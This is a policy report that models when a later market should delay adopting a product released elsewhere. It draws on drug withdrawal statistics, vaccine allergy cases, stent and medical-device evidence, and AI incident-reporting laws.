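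A regulator would also have to check that the evidence concerns the product on offer, whoever wrote it. WHO makes this the first step in every form of reliance. For a tablet, it mostly means comparing ingredients and factories. But an AI company can change a model's filters, its instructions or the model itself without changing the name. A regulator could require the company to list every difference between the product that was assessed and the one now on offer, as the MHRA requires of drug companies. For Fable 5 in July 2026, that list would have had to include the coding tasks that Anthropic had rerouted to an older model since June.

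## When waiting pays: a calculation

People who see regional delay as a loss and people who see it as protection may disagree only about a few numbers. A small model shows which ones. In the model, the decision is how many months, *L*, to delay release in a later market after the first market's launch. All values are illustrative.

- Each user gains a benefit *b* from a month of use. Setting *b* = 1 makes one month's use the unit for everything else.
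- With probability *p*, the product has a hidden defect that does harm *h* per user per month until someone finds it. This is an average over all users, so *h* = 60 could mean that one user in a hundred suffers a monthly harm as bad as losing 6,000 months of use.
- The first market finds the defect at a rate λ per month, which takes 1/λ months on average. The company then repairs the product everywhere at once.
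- Of the defects that would hurt people in the later market, a share τ also appears in the first. The rest surface only after the local launch, however long the region waits.

Waiting costs *bL* in lost use. The chance that the first market has still not found a shared defect after *L* months is e^(−λL). In that case, the search will last another 1/λ months on average, because the discovery rate is constant. Multiplying these terms gives the expected harm after the local launch, and the total cost per user is:

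C(*L*) = *bL* + τ*ph* · e^(−λL)/λ + a constant

The constant is the harm from purely local defects, which waiting does not change. Waiting slightly longer costs *b* per month and saves τ*ph* · e^(−λL) per month. The best wait, *L*\*, is the point at which these are equal:

*L*\* = ln(τ*ph*/*b*)/λ if τ*ph* is greater than *b*, and zero otherwise

If *b* = 1, *p* = 0.05, *h* = 60, τ = 0.8 and λ = 0.5 (an average of two months to discovery), the best wait is about 1.75 months, which lowers the expected loss from 4.8 to 3.75. Any wait beyond about 4.2 months is worse than launching at once, and a nine-month wait raises the expected loss to 9.05. If the chance of a defect is 1 per cent instead of 5, the best wait is zero.

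The term τ*ph* is the monthly harm that people in the later market should expect from shared defects if they start using the product on the day of its first release. Any delay is worthwhile only if this expected harm exceeds the whole monthly benefit.

Supporters of reliance would try to reduce *p* instead of choosing a better *L*. Suppose the later regulator checks the first market's test results and can use them to remove 60 per cent of the shared defects before launch. The total loss from launching at once is then 1.92, about half that of the best wait without the check. Even if the check takes a month, the total is only 2.16. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of reliance, since the defects easiest to see in test results are probably also the ones users would find first.

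### Harm that a repair cannot undo

Some harms remain after the company fixes the product. A patient may have lost a kidney, or a criminal may already have the stolen data. To include them, add a one-off harm *H* to everyone who adopted the product before discovery. The best wait becomes:

*L*\* = ln(τ*p*(*h* + λ*H*)/*b*)/λ

This again applies only when the expression inside the logarithm is above 1. With a 1 per cent chance of a defect and *H* = 200, the best wait rises from zero to about half a month. The table compares total costs, leaving out the constant.

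| Wait in months | 5% chance of a defect | 1% chance | 1% chance, with one-off harm of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.80 | 0.96 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 4.24 | 1.25 | 2.49 |
| 1.75 | 3.75 | 2.15 | 2.82 |
| 3 | 4.07 | 3.21 | 3.57 |
| 9 | 9.05 | 9.01 | 9.03 |

In the last column, the best wait saves only 0.07, or about two days' use per person. Waiting saves far more when the one-off harm is much larger. With *H* = 10,000 and the chance of a defect still at 1 per cent, the expected loss from launching at once is about 81, and the best wait is 7.4 months. The expected loss from a nine-month wait is 9.9, so a regulator who waits somewhat too long loses little. Thalidomide is an example of this kind of harm, because withdrawing the drug could not help children already born with damaged limbs.

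A slow repair has the same effect as a one-off harm. If pharmacies and doctors need *r* months to stop using a drug after someone discovers the defect, each earlier user suffers extra harm of *h* × *r*, which replaces *H* in the formula. Waiting is therefore worth more when a product is hard to recall.

The formulas also assume that everyone in the region starts using the product on launch day, that the discovery rate never changes, and that the regulator knows all the values, cares only about averages, and fixes the date in advance. If the region could launch as soon as someone found and repaired the defect, it should set a slightly later deadline, 1.80 months instead of 1.75 in the main example. The least realistic assumption may be that the later market's own users do nothing to speed up discovery. Economists who study AI adoption disagree about whether they do.

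### Learning from time and learning from use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) formalizes the case for slow adoption. In its model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors cannot switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from disaster, which depends on how likely the disaster is to arrive soon, how likely the sector is to be stuck, and how much it would then lose. When *h* is zero, the formula above makes the same comparison, because the region waits as long as τ*p*λ*H* exceeds *b*.

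The numerical example assumes a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology are then stuck with damages of one to five times their output. Under the best policy, full adoption takes about 40 years. It takes almost 60 if the new technology improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. When damages are small, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead.

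Adoption is slow partly because the planner learns slowly. Under the model's updating rule, 20 years without a disaster lower the estimated risk only from 20 to about 8 per cent. The planner also learns at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity and argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that early use might help people learn, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors.

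*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents a two-period model in which harm shows up only through use. The chance of detecting a harmful technology in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it. Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage from a harmful technology is 4, the chance that it is harmful is 30 per cent, and the second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But it reveals whether the technology is harmful, and being able to continue if it is safe is worth 0.63, so adopting is better than abstaining.

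The next table shows how the chance to learn changes first-period adoption in Gans's model. An optimist expects the benefits to exceed the harm, and a pessimist expects the reverse.

| Source of evidence | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist, possibly faster for a pessimist |
| Tests that need no adoption | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

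Evidence from the first market arrives whether or not a later market launches, like evidence from the laboratory in the bottom row. So under the calculation, the best choice for the later market is to launch without waiting if people expect the product to be beneficial, unless it may do irreversible harm.

However, use in the later market can also produce evidence. If that market is as large as the first and doubles the discovery rate after launch, its best wait in the main example falls from 1.75 months to about 11 days. Counting harm in both regions weakens the case for waiting further. When discovery depends only on total use, finding a shared defect takes the same number of user-months on average, wherever the users live. Delay then moves recurring harm from the later market to the first without reducing the total, and the later market also loses the use of the product. But a staggered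 launch does reduce one-off harm, because fewer people have adopted the product by the time someone finds the defect.

More users do not always bring faster discovery, because some side effects become visible only with time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning from both use and the passage of time. It recommends a cap on how quickly a company can expand a technology, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Of all the policies in the model, this cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company knows or how far the company's interests differ from the public's. A regional delay is a crude version of such a cap, because it limits use by place of residence and may end on a date unrelated to the evidence.

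A region could also begin with a small local trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) suggests this for companies adopting AI, and finds that a pilot beats waiting only if what the company learns about its own organisation is worth more than the pilot costs. For a region, the corresponding gain comes from finding purely local defects, which waiting will not reveal.

### Why everyone may wait

If a region can learn freely from use elsewhere, each region would prefer that another go first. Bolton and Harris (1999) described this as a free-rider problem, since information that everyone can see is a public good. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) begins with health authorities in different jurisdictions that must decide how many patients should get a new drug. The drug is either better than the existing one or useless, and the first success anywhere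 proves that it works. Until then, all the authorities grow more doubtful each month.

Suppose a good drug is worth twice the existing one, and its successes arrive at a rate equal to the authorities' discount rate. By the formula in Keller and colleagues, a single authority would stop testing once the chance that the drug works fell to 1 in 3. Ten authorities working together should continue until it fell to 1 in 12, because each result helps all ten. But if the ten act separately and follow the same strategy, they stop at 1 in 3, like a single authority. Starting from even odds, the cooperating authorities would do about three and a half times as much testing as those acting separately before giving up on a drug with no successes.

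That model is about discovering benefits. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) models the discovery of faults, which is closer to product safety. Its example is Airbus, which went back to an older type of battery for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected in several fires on Boeing's 787. In this model, each user is more willing to try the technology when there are other users than it would be alone. If the technology looks like a good bet from the start, everyone adopts it immediately and stops at the first breakdown that proves it bad, which is also the best outcome for the group. Free-riding causes trouble only when the technology looks like a bad bet in the short run but might be worth testing. The incentive to wait is therefore weak for an ordinary useful product and strongest for a doubtful one.

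Publishing safety results can strengthen that incentive. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) finds that people experiment more when they can see what others do but not how it turns out. Secrecy is a poor remedy for regional delay, however, because the later market needs the results to avoid the harm, and secrecy can lead to too much experimentation. Regions might also deter free-riding by making their experience less useful to others. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) shows that districts may choose policies that differ from their neighbours' for this reason, even when similar policies would be best overall. In the regional calculation, this would lower τ.

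In these models, the regions decide when a system is released. For most AI products, though, the company chooses the launch dates, and it can earn money in the first market while it waits to enter the second. It has no reason to delay release everywhere just because each government would like another country to go first.

### The disputed quantities

Slower discovery changes the best wait differently for each type of harm. In the main example, if discovery takes 20 months on average instead of two, the best wait grows from 1.75 months to about 17.5. But with a 1 per cent chance of a defect and a one-off harm of 200, the best wait falls to zero once discovery takes more than about three months on average. The first market is then so unlikely to find a defect in any given month that the later market loses more benefit by waiting than it avoids in harm. Evidence that harms surface slowly therefore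 does not by itself show that a region should wait longer.

In the main example, no wait is worthwhile unless the transfer share τ exceeds one third. It also matters whether the evidence already exists. Healthcare Economist's *Should you adopt a new treatment if the only evidence comes from other countries?* (2026) describes a model by Liang and Jiao that weights foreign trial results from zero to one by their local relevance. Below a weight of 0.3, waiting for a local trial was best. Above 0.3, adopting the drug while requiring the trial was better, and above 0.6 even adopting it without a trial was better than waiting. High relevance thus favours early adoption if the foreign results are already available, but waiting if the first market is about to produce them.

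The lost benefit, *b*, is the system's advantage over whatever people use while they wait. If a rival product provides nine tenths of the value, *b* falls to 0.1 and the best wait in the main example rises to more than six months. If *b* is 2.4 or more, the best wait is zero. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008) applies the same principle to irreversible decisions about new treatments, where delaying for a trial is worthwhile only if the evidence is worth more than what is given up to get it, including the benefit lost by patients who go untreated.

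People also disagree about whether a delay destroys a benefit or only postpones it. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* (Krebs, Bubela and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical drug with a 65 per cent chance of curing a patient, against 55 per cent for the existing treatment. A two-year delay for another trial loses 127.4 years of healthy life, but better treatment choices afterwards gain 435.5. The loss is small because each untreated patient loses only a tenth of a year for every year of delay, as though a patient who missed the cure could still have it later. If the 900 patients who go without the drug lost that chance for good, they would lose about 790 healthy years by the example's values, and the delay would do more harm than good.

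Finally, the calculation assumes that a region avoids the harm by not using the product. That is true of a pill's side effects, but a criminal in the first market can use an AI model to attack computers in a country where nobody can buy it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of when developers should publish an AI system's weights, therefore subtracts the harm that accumulates before release as well as the losses from delay. The regional calculation needs a similar correction, because waiting can prevent only the harm that depends on local use. In the main example, it is best not to wait at all if more than about 58 per cent of the harm reaches the later market regardless of its launch date.

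## How long drug harms take to surface, and whether withdrawals spread

The main example in the calculation assumed that the first market would take two months, on average, to find a hidden defect. With medicines it usually takes years. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed the 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 until early 2017. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the FDA's strongest kind) and safety communications, which are public alerts about a newly recognised risk. Of the 222 medicines, 71, or 32 per cent, had at least one such event. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and only three withdrawals.

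Among those 71 medicines, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Only a quarter had one within two and a half years, which is about 8 per cent of all the medicines approved. A region that waited two and a half years for every new American medicine would have gained an official safety finding about one in twelve of them. The calculation also assumed that discovery is equally likely in every month. With a median of 4.2 years, a quarter of first events would then occur within 21 months. It took 30 months to reach that share, so a region would learn even less from a short wait than the calculation implies.

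These dates only roughly show when a harm became known. Doctors may have suspected a problem long before the FDA acted, and an attentive foreign regulator could have heard about it then. But some of the medicines were sold abroad before the FDA approved them, so their harms took longer to surface than the American dates suggest. Part of the delay is unavoidable because most pivotal trials behind FDA approvals follow patients for six months or less, according to MDedge.

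Other counts give different medians, largely because they measure different things. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 69 per cent of 52 cancer drugs approved on early evidence from 2011 to 2020 had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. But most of these actions were ordinary new warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count, and only six drugs received a new boxed warning. An older American study, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, found that half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. It also estimated a 20 per cent chance of a boxed warning or withdrawal over 25 years. Studies with longer follow-up tend to give longer medians because they capture harms that surface later.

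Kameyama, Hosaka and Maeda (2024) found in *Has risk management plan system influenced the speed of package insert revisions* that new warnings of serious reactions in Japan came a median of 32 months after approval. The median was the same in the decades before and after 2013, when companies first had to submit a plan listing the risks they were watching. Warnings about risks already in the plan came no sooner than the others, but there were only 14 such warnings.

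### From first report to withdrawal

Once somebody reports a harm, regulators may still take years to act. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examines prescription medicines that companies or regulators withdrew, almost all between 1953 and 2013. Liver damage was the most common reason (81 medicines), followed by immune reactions (79). Deaths contributed to 114 withdrawals. For 330 medicines, the best evidence before the first withdrawal was case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients.

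The median time from the first published report of the reaction to the first withdrawal anywhere was six years, and three years for medicines launched after 1960. Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent improvement in this interval. Rawson (2016), in *Drug Safety*, grouped the same medicines by launch date and disagreed. The table gives Rawson's medians in years.

| Launch period | Medicines | Launch to first report | First report to withdrawal | Launch to withdrawal |
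|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1961 | 187 | 20 | 16 | 37 |
| 1961–1975 | 131 | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| 1976–1990 | 75 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 1991–2013 | 69 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Some of this fall occurs because the data end in 2013. A medicine launched in 2005 was counted only if it was withdrawn by then, so the slower harms of recent medicines are missing. Surveillance probably improved, but three years is the typical time only for harms that surfaced before the data ended.

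### Whether other countries follow

Only 43 of the 462 medicines, or 9 per cent, were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Onakpoya and colleagues did not know where each medicine had been on sale, so these figures may overstate the failure to learn from foreign evidence. Some of the 179 may have been sold in only one country. Their earlier study of 95 medicines that companies or regulators withdrew after deaths is more informative. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug withdrawal delays are causing avoidable deaths, investigation finds*, 26 of the 95 were withdrawn from every country where they had been sold, and 16 were still on sale somewhere.

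Regulators with the same evidence can also reach different decisions. Europe and New Zealand withdrew the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, while the United States, Canada and Australia kept it under tight restrictions. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) identified 78 drugs that the FDA had withdrawn since 1955 and another 88 that manufacturers had discontinued, often for commercial reasons. Fifteen of the 78 are still approved in at least one EU country. Regulators can disagree without any of them being wrong, because a drug's risk may be worth taking only where doctors lack a good alternative.

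Poorer countries may be slower to withdraw a drug after others do. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* (Charles, Onakpoya and colleagues, 2019) found that all but one of 137 national lists of priority medicines contained a medicine that some other country had withdrawn or refused. Thioridazine, an antipsychotic withdrawn worldwide in 2005 because it disturbed the heart's rhythm, was on 39 lists. These counts exaggerate the problem, though, because some lists were out of date. Syria's, for example, dated from 2008 and included a drug that was not withdrawn until 2011. A listed medicine may also no longer be in use.

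Most of this evidence comes from countries where the medicine was already on sale. A regulator that has yet to approve it has an easier decision, because no local patients depend on it and no local company has sales to defend, so slow or patchy withdrawals elsewhere do not show that this regulator would approve a drug despite known harm. The withdrawals do show that it cannot count on regulators in the first market to settle, during a short wait, whether the drug is safe enough to sell.

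### Britain and the United States

Britain received many new drugs before the United States did, so if waiting protected later markets, the United States should have had fewer withdrawals. The earliest comparison found little difference. *Drug discontinuations in the United Kingdom and the United States* (Bakke, Wardell and Lasagna, 1984) listed 24 drugs that left either market between 1964 and 1983 amid questions about their safety. Ten had been approved in both countries, ten only in Britain and four only in the United States. Among drugs introduced after 1974, the United States had discontinued four and Britain three. But those drugs had been on sale for nine years at most, and the median time from launch to first withdrawal in Onakpoya and colleagues' data is ten years for medicines launched after 1960, so the comparison was too early to capture many of the withdrawals.

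Over a later period, 1971 to 1992, Britain had 24 safety withdrawals and the United States nine. Abraham and Davis (2005), in *A comparative analysis of drug safety withdrawals*, interviewed regulators and industry scientists and used previously unavailable regulatory data to test five explanations:

- Britain simply approved more drugs.
- Companies took their less safe drugs to Britain first.
- British regulators were better at spotting problems after launch.
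- Slow American reviews gave the FDA time to learn from harm in Britain and the rest of Europe.
- The FDA was stricter and rejected more unsafe drugs.

The first explanation can account for part of the gap. In the nine fields of medicine that Wardell and Lasagna studied, 159 of the new drugs had reached Britain by the end of 1971 and 103 had reached the United States, or about 1.5 to one. If that ratio stayed similar, Britain still had more withdrawals than its extra approvals would explain. Abraham and Davis concluded that the main reason was stricter American review rather than learning from British patients. Kelsey's review of thalidomide fits this explanation. But strictness is hard to separate from learning, because a strict review usually takes longer and so leaves more time for news from abroad.

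Abraham and Davis also inferred that the faster reviews of the 1990s were probably making drugs less safe. Researchers at Tufts University disagreed, according to Reuters Events' *Study finds no link between drug safety and US approval speed*. American drugs withdrawn since 1980 had taken an average of 2.14 years to approve, compared with 2.08 years for all drugs approved in that time. Downing and colleagues' results support the Tufts view of speed by itself, since medicines reviewed in under 200 days had about half as many later safety events as those reviewed more slowly. However, medicines approved close to a regulatory deadline had nearly twice as many as other medicines, which supports Carpenter and colleagues' concern about deadlines.

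### Why a low count is ambiguous

The number of withdrawals in a country depends on several things besides how dangerous its medicines are:

withdrawals = medicines approved × share with an unacceptable harm × share of those harms detected × share of detected harms that lead to withdrawal

Suppose manufacturers offer ten dangerous medicines to each of three countries. The first country's careful reviewers reject eight, and it later withdraws the other two. The second waits while eight prove harmful abroad, then admits the other two and later withdraws them. The third admits all ten but detects the harm from only two, which it withdraws. Each country records two withdrawals, but people in the third are still taking eight dangerous medicines.

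Africa resembles the third country more than the first. Onakpoya and colleagues counted 63 medicines withdrawn there and 309 in Europe. They cite a WHO finding that only 4 per cent of African countries had even moderately developed systems for monitoring drug safety. Rich countries also kept poor records. In 1984 a member of the British parliament asked for a list of drugs withdrawn over side effects since 1970. The minister, Kenneth Clarke, replied that the government had "no ready means of identifying those products" (Hansard, 1984). Companies did not have to give a reason for cancelling a licence, so researchers comparing Britain with other countries had to reconstruct the record themselves.

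### The first day of Britain's Covid-19 vaccinations

Some harms surface quickly. Britain began vaccinating people with the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 8 December 2020, before any other Western country. That day, two health workers with a history of severe allergies had anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction. According to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19*, the FDA and Pfizer said the vaccine's phase 3 trial had shown no sign of the problem. On 9 December, British authorities advised people with a significant history of allergic reactions not to have the vaccine, according to Fortune's *U.K. warns people with history of severe allergic reactions* (2020). That evening, the MHRA sent vaccination centres new guidance, which also took account of a possible third case, according to Raine's *Confirmation of guidance to vaccination centres on managing allergic reactions* (2020).

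On 10 December, before the vaccine was available in the United States, American officials said that because of the British cases Pfizer would have to monitor anaphylaxis more closely and submit data on it, according to Deccan Herald's *Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine and allergies*. The American label told clinics not to vaccinate anyone with a known severe allergy to an ingredient and to have emergency treatment ready. The British cases had less to do with the label, because the FDA and Pfizer had been working on it for weeks, and Allergic Living's *As FDA Approves COVID-19 Vaccine, Experts Seek to Calm Allergy Fears* (2020) notes that emergency treatment is standard at vaccinations.

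Britain also overreacted to the early evidence. Its first warning covered a wide range of allergies, but officials soon narrowed it to people who had had anaphylaxis from a food, medicine or vaccine. American advisers wanted guidance to go further and make clear that even people with severe food allergies could have the vaccine, according to Pink Sheet's *CDC 'Threading A Needle' On COVID Vaccine Contraindication Guidance After ACIP Vote*.

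Emails released by the MHRA (2020) show that it sent American officials further reports on 16 December, and that one official asked to use them at an advisory meeting the next day. Medical Xpress' *US to revise COVID vaccine guidance after allergic reactions* (2020) reported that by then two health workers in Alaska had also reacted to the vaccine, one seriously enough to go to hospital, and the FDA was revising its fact sheet for recipients. Britain's lead of less than a week gave American clinics a useful warning, but they would have discovered the problem almost immediately anyway.

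### Which harms a short wait can catch

Anaphylaxis surfaced on the first day because it follows an injection within minutes, when staff are watching and no other cause is likely. If 500,000 people use a product during a three-month lag, even an immediate reaction as rare as 1 in 100,000 produces about five cases. A harm that affects 1 in 100 but takes ten years to appear will eventually injure 5,000 of them, but none of those injuries will appear before the product launches in the later market.

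| Harm | Time to surface | What made it easy or hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis after the Covid-19 vaccine | First day | Immediate reaction, with staff present |
| Metabolic disorders, mostly from one class of diabetes drugs, in Japan | Median 10 months | Many patients, and an effect that fits how the drugs work |
| Eye disorders, mostly from new cancer drugs, in Japan | Median 6.6 years | Few patients and an unfamiliar type of drug |
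| Heart valve damage from the diet drug fenfluramine | Over 25 years | Doctors were slow to connect it with the drug |

The Japanese figures are times from approval to a new warning. The 6.6 years for eye disorders is a rough figure because it is based on only four warnings, but Kameyama and colleagues likewise attribute the differences in speed to the number of patients and how easily doctors can establish the cause.

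Harms that are already common for other reasons are especially hard to attribute to a drug. Suppose a painkiller raises the yearly rate of heart attacks from 10 to 13 per 1,000 patients. A doctor with 100 patients on it would expect one heart attack a year without the drug and 1.3 with it, which is too small a difference for any individual doctor to notice. Rofecoxib, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004, did raise the risk of heart attacks. Charles and colleagues cite an estimate that its class of drugs caused about 30,000 extra deaths in the United States before they were withdrawn. Finding such a harm requires a large comparison between users and similar non-users, which extra months of ordinary use can't replace.

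Some AI harms, like anaphylaxis, appear immediately. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, or an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the session record usually shows the cause. A popular system may have millions of users within days, so even very rare failures of this kind can appear early. The waits of two to eighteen months that Europeans have had for AI products are long enough to reveal many of them.

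A harm that needs years to develop will not appear sooner because more people use the system. A student who leaves all their writing to a chatbot may not notice the lost practice until much later, nor may a professional who gradually loses a skill. Emotional dependence can build up over months, and it is hard to tell whether the chatbot made a user lonely or lonely people use it more. Bias in hiring software could be found faster. Each rejected applicant sees only one decision, but an investigator with access to thousands could find the pattern in weeks. Delaying release in a later market helps in this case only if somebody compares those decisions.

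AI companies also replace their models much faster than drug companies replace medicines. If a harm took four years to surface, as the typical safety problem did in Downing and colleagues' data, the model that caused it would probably be out of use by then. A market that waited that long could still learn something about chatbots in general, but it would have to go without several generations of them.

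## Whether use in an early market produces evidence by itself

People in a later market learn nothing from a failure in an earlier one, even if it appears on the first day, unless somebody records it and passes the record on. Medical devices, many of which for years reached Europe well before the United States, show how easily failures can go unrecorded or unshared.

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) examines coronary stents between 2004 and 2013. A coronary stent is a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed heart artery open. To sell one in the United States, a company usually had to show the FDA in a large randomised trial that the stent was safe and effective. In Europe, the company paid a private certifier, called a notified body, to check the stent's safety and performance, and a smaller, cheaper trial was usually enough.

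| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents on sale, average | 39 | 11 |
| Products with a published trial before launch | 20% | 86% |
| Median patients in those trials | 280 | 1,313 |
| Median total length of those trials | 19 months | 28 months |

Stent models sold in both Europe and the United States reached Europe 10 months earlier on average. The gap was 17 months for the more advanced type, which releases a drug to stop scar tissue from blocking the artery again. About four fifths of the models sold in Europe never reached the United States, but they made up only 23 per cent of the stents that European doctors implanted.

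### What European doctors learned about stents

Grennan and Town had monthly purchasing data from 416 European and 372 American hospitals but no records of patient outcomes, so they inferred what doctors knew from what hospitals bought. As doctors learn how good a new stent is, its share of use should fluctuate less, and cautious doctors should use it more because they are less uncertain about its quality.

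This happened in Europe with stents that were in American trials at the time. Over their first two years on the European market, the fluctuations fell by more than half, and use rose about 2.7 times relative to the number of patients who got no stent. For stents not in American trials, the fluctuations fell by only about 15 per cent and use rose by about half. Both groups started with similar uncertainty, so there was as much to learn about one as about the other.

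Trial results could also be unfavorable. A stent called CoStar had looked promising in early results from a small sample, but in the full American trial it worked less well than existing stents, and its European sales collapsed.

Grennan and Town then fitted a model in which doctors' uncertainty about a stent's quality shrinks as information arrives:

σ² = 1/(*K* + *um* + *cn*)

Here σ is the remaining uncertainty and *K* is what doctors know at launch. Doctors learn at a monthly rate of *u* during *m* months of ordinary use and *c* during *n* months in an American trial. The estimates were zero for *u* and 1.61 for *c*. Two years in an American trial would therefore reduce σ from 0.19 to 0.12, while two years of ordinary use would leave it unchanged.

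A year of American trials would also improve doctors' choices. The average gap between how well a stent worked and how well the doctor expected it to work would fall from the equivalent of $560 per patient to $348.

The estimate of how much Europe learned from use is zero, but the margin of error allows *u* to be as high as about 0.45, in which case two years of use would reduce σ to 0.16. In the simple comparison of the two groups, the differences in how much use grew and how much it settled down could also be due to chance. There is good evidence that doctors learned much more from trials than from use, but it does not rule out some learning from use.

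The most likely reason for the difference is that nobody in Europe systematically recorded which patient received which stent and what happened afterwards. A single doctor sees too few patients to notice a modest difference between two stents, as with the painkiller that raised the rate of heart attacks. The difference would be obvious only if somebody combined cases from across the continent.

In this example, information went mainly from the later market to the first. American patients waited while companies ran trials for the FDA, and European doctors, who already had the stents, used the results. Grennan and Town estimate that if the United States had required no more testing than Europe, the total value of stents to European patients and manufacturers would have fallen by 6.4 per cent. Access to American trials also gave Europe less reason to require its own. Stricter European testing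 would have added about 4 to 6 per cent to that value without the American results, but only 1 to 3 per cent with them.

Good post-market surveillance of stents would raise their total value by an estimated 15 to 18 per cent if doctors learned as much from ordinary use as from a trial and recording the results cost nothing extra. Regulators would then have no reason to require longer trials before launch. This is the best possible case, since patients in ordinary use are not assigned to stents at random and collecting data costs money. But ordinary use involves many more patients and could reveal rare events that a trial would miss.

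The study covers only stents, and in a summary for LSE Business Review, Grennan and Town advised care in applying the results elsewhere. The specialists who implant stents follow new research unusually closely, so buyers of an ordinary consumer product would probably learn even less without organised records. But both regions checked stents for basic safety, and the study measures only the value of further evidence on how well they worked. It cannot show whether European use would have exposed a dangerous fault, such as a stent breaking apart inside patients, which would attract attention much faster than slightly worse performance.

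### Recalls of devices that Europe approved first

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 heart, bone and nerve devices that Europe approved between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. Of the 232 devices that Europe approved first, 27 per cent had an alert or recall, compared with 14 per cent of the 77 that the United States approved first. After adjustment for the type of device, the size of the company and other factors, the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for the devices that Europe approved first, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 6.2.

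Devices that went to Europe first may have been riskier from the beginning, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that Europeans tested them on behalf of Americans. The United States had not approved 103 of the 232 devices at all. Some of these may have been too weak to pass an American trial, and a company with thin evidence has good reason to start where regulators require less. The adjusted estimate treats Europe-only devices separately, so they probably don't explain the whole difference, but the other devices that went to Europe first may also have been riskier.

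To show that Americans gained from European experience, researchers would have to find that devices that reached the United States after a longer wait caused less harm there. Hwang and colleagues compared devices with each other and did not measure harm in each region. The lags in their data vary enough that they would suit such a study. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports a median gap between approvals of one month for devices that took the FDA's easier route, which requires similarity to an existing product, and 36 months for those that needed a full new application.

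Other comparisons are consistent with Europe having admitted weaker devices. Grennan and Town describe an FDA list of 12 devices that Europe had approved and the United States had not. Four had seriously harmed patients, and the FDA judged that the other eight would have failed its effectiveness test. The FDA chose the examples while defending its own standards, so the list shows that such devices existed but not how common they were.

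In an average month, almost half of the stents that European doctors implanted were not yet available in the United States, and many never would be. So Hwang exaggerated, at least about stents, in telling TCTMD that European doctors "essentially" don't use devices before clinical trial results are available, and wait for the American results. If doctors did wait, the early European launch would produce little experience for anyone to learn from.

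### Records that outsiders could not use

Even where European companies and certifiers had evidence, other people often could not get it. In *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) wanted to compare the evidence behind approvals in the two regions. Because no information was available on the clinical data that European certifiers had used, they relied on assessments that Austria had made when deciding whether to pay for the devices. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that one certifier refused to share data, saying that it worked for the manufacturer and that clinical data were commercially sensitive.

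Manufacturers also disclosed little after safety problems arose. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes a study of British recalls between 2006 and 2010. Researchers asked the makers of 192 devices for details of the safety problem and the clinical evidence behind the original approval. Only four provided them.

More recently, both regions have relied increasingly on registries, which record who received a device and how they did afterwards, but *From Registry to Reality* notes that clinical outcome data exist for only a small minority of devices, including high-risk ones. The FDA has also introduced a unique identifier for each device, which would help researchers connect a patient's later illness with a particular product. Doing this on a large scale would require insurance claims to include the identifier, and people were still debating whether they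 should when Grennan and Town wrote.

### Who must report AI incidents

The United States is usually the first market for an American AI product, so a regulator in a later market would mostly want American evidence. Some states have begun to require such evidence. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 came first. It aims to produce more evidence about AI risks to better inform later policies, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

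The EU has one set of reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for the most powerful general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice adds detailed deadlines to the second set for companies that sign it.

| Rules | What a company must report | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
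| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving the most powerful models | State authorities | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and major disruption of critical infrastructure | The national authority where the incident happened | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure |
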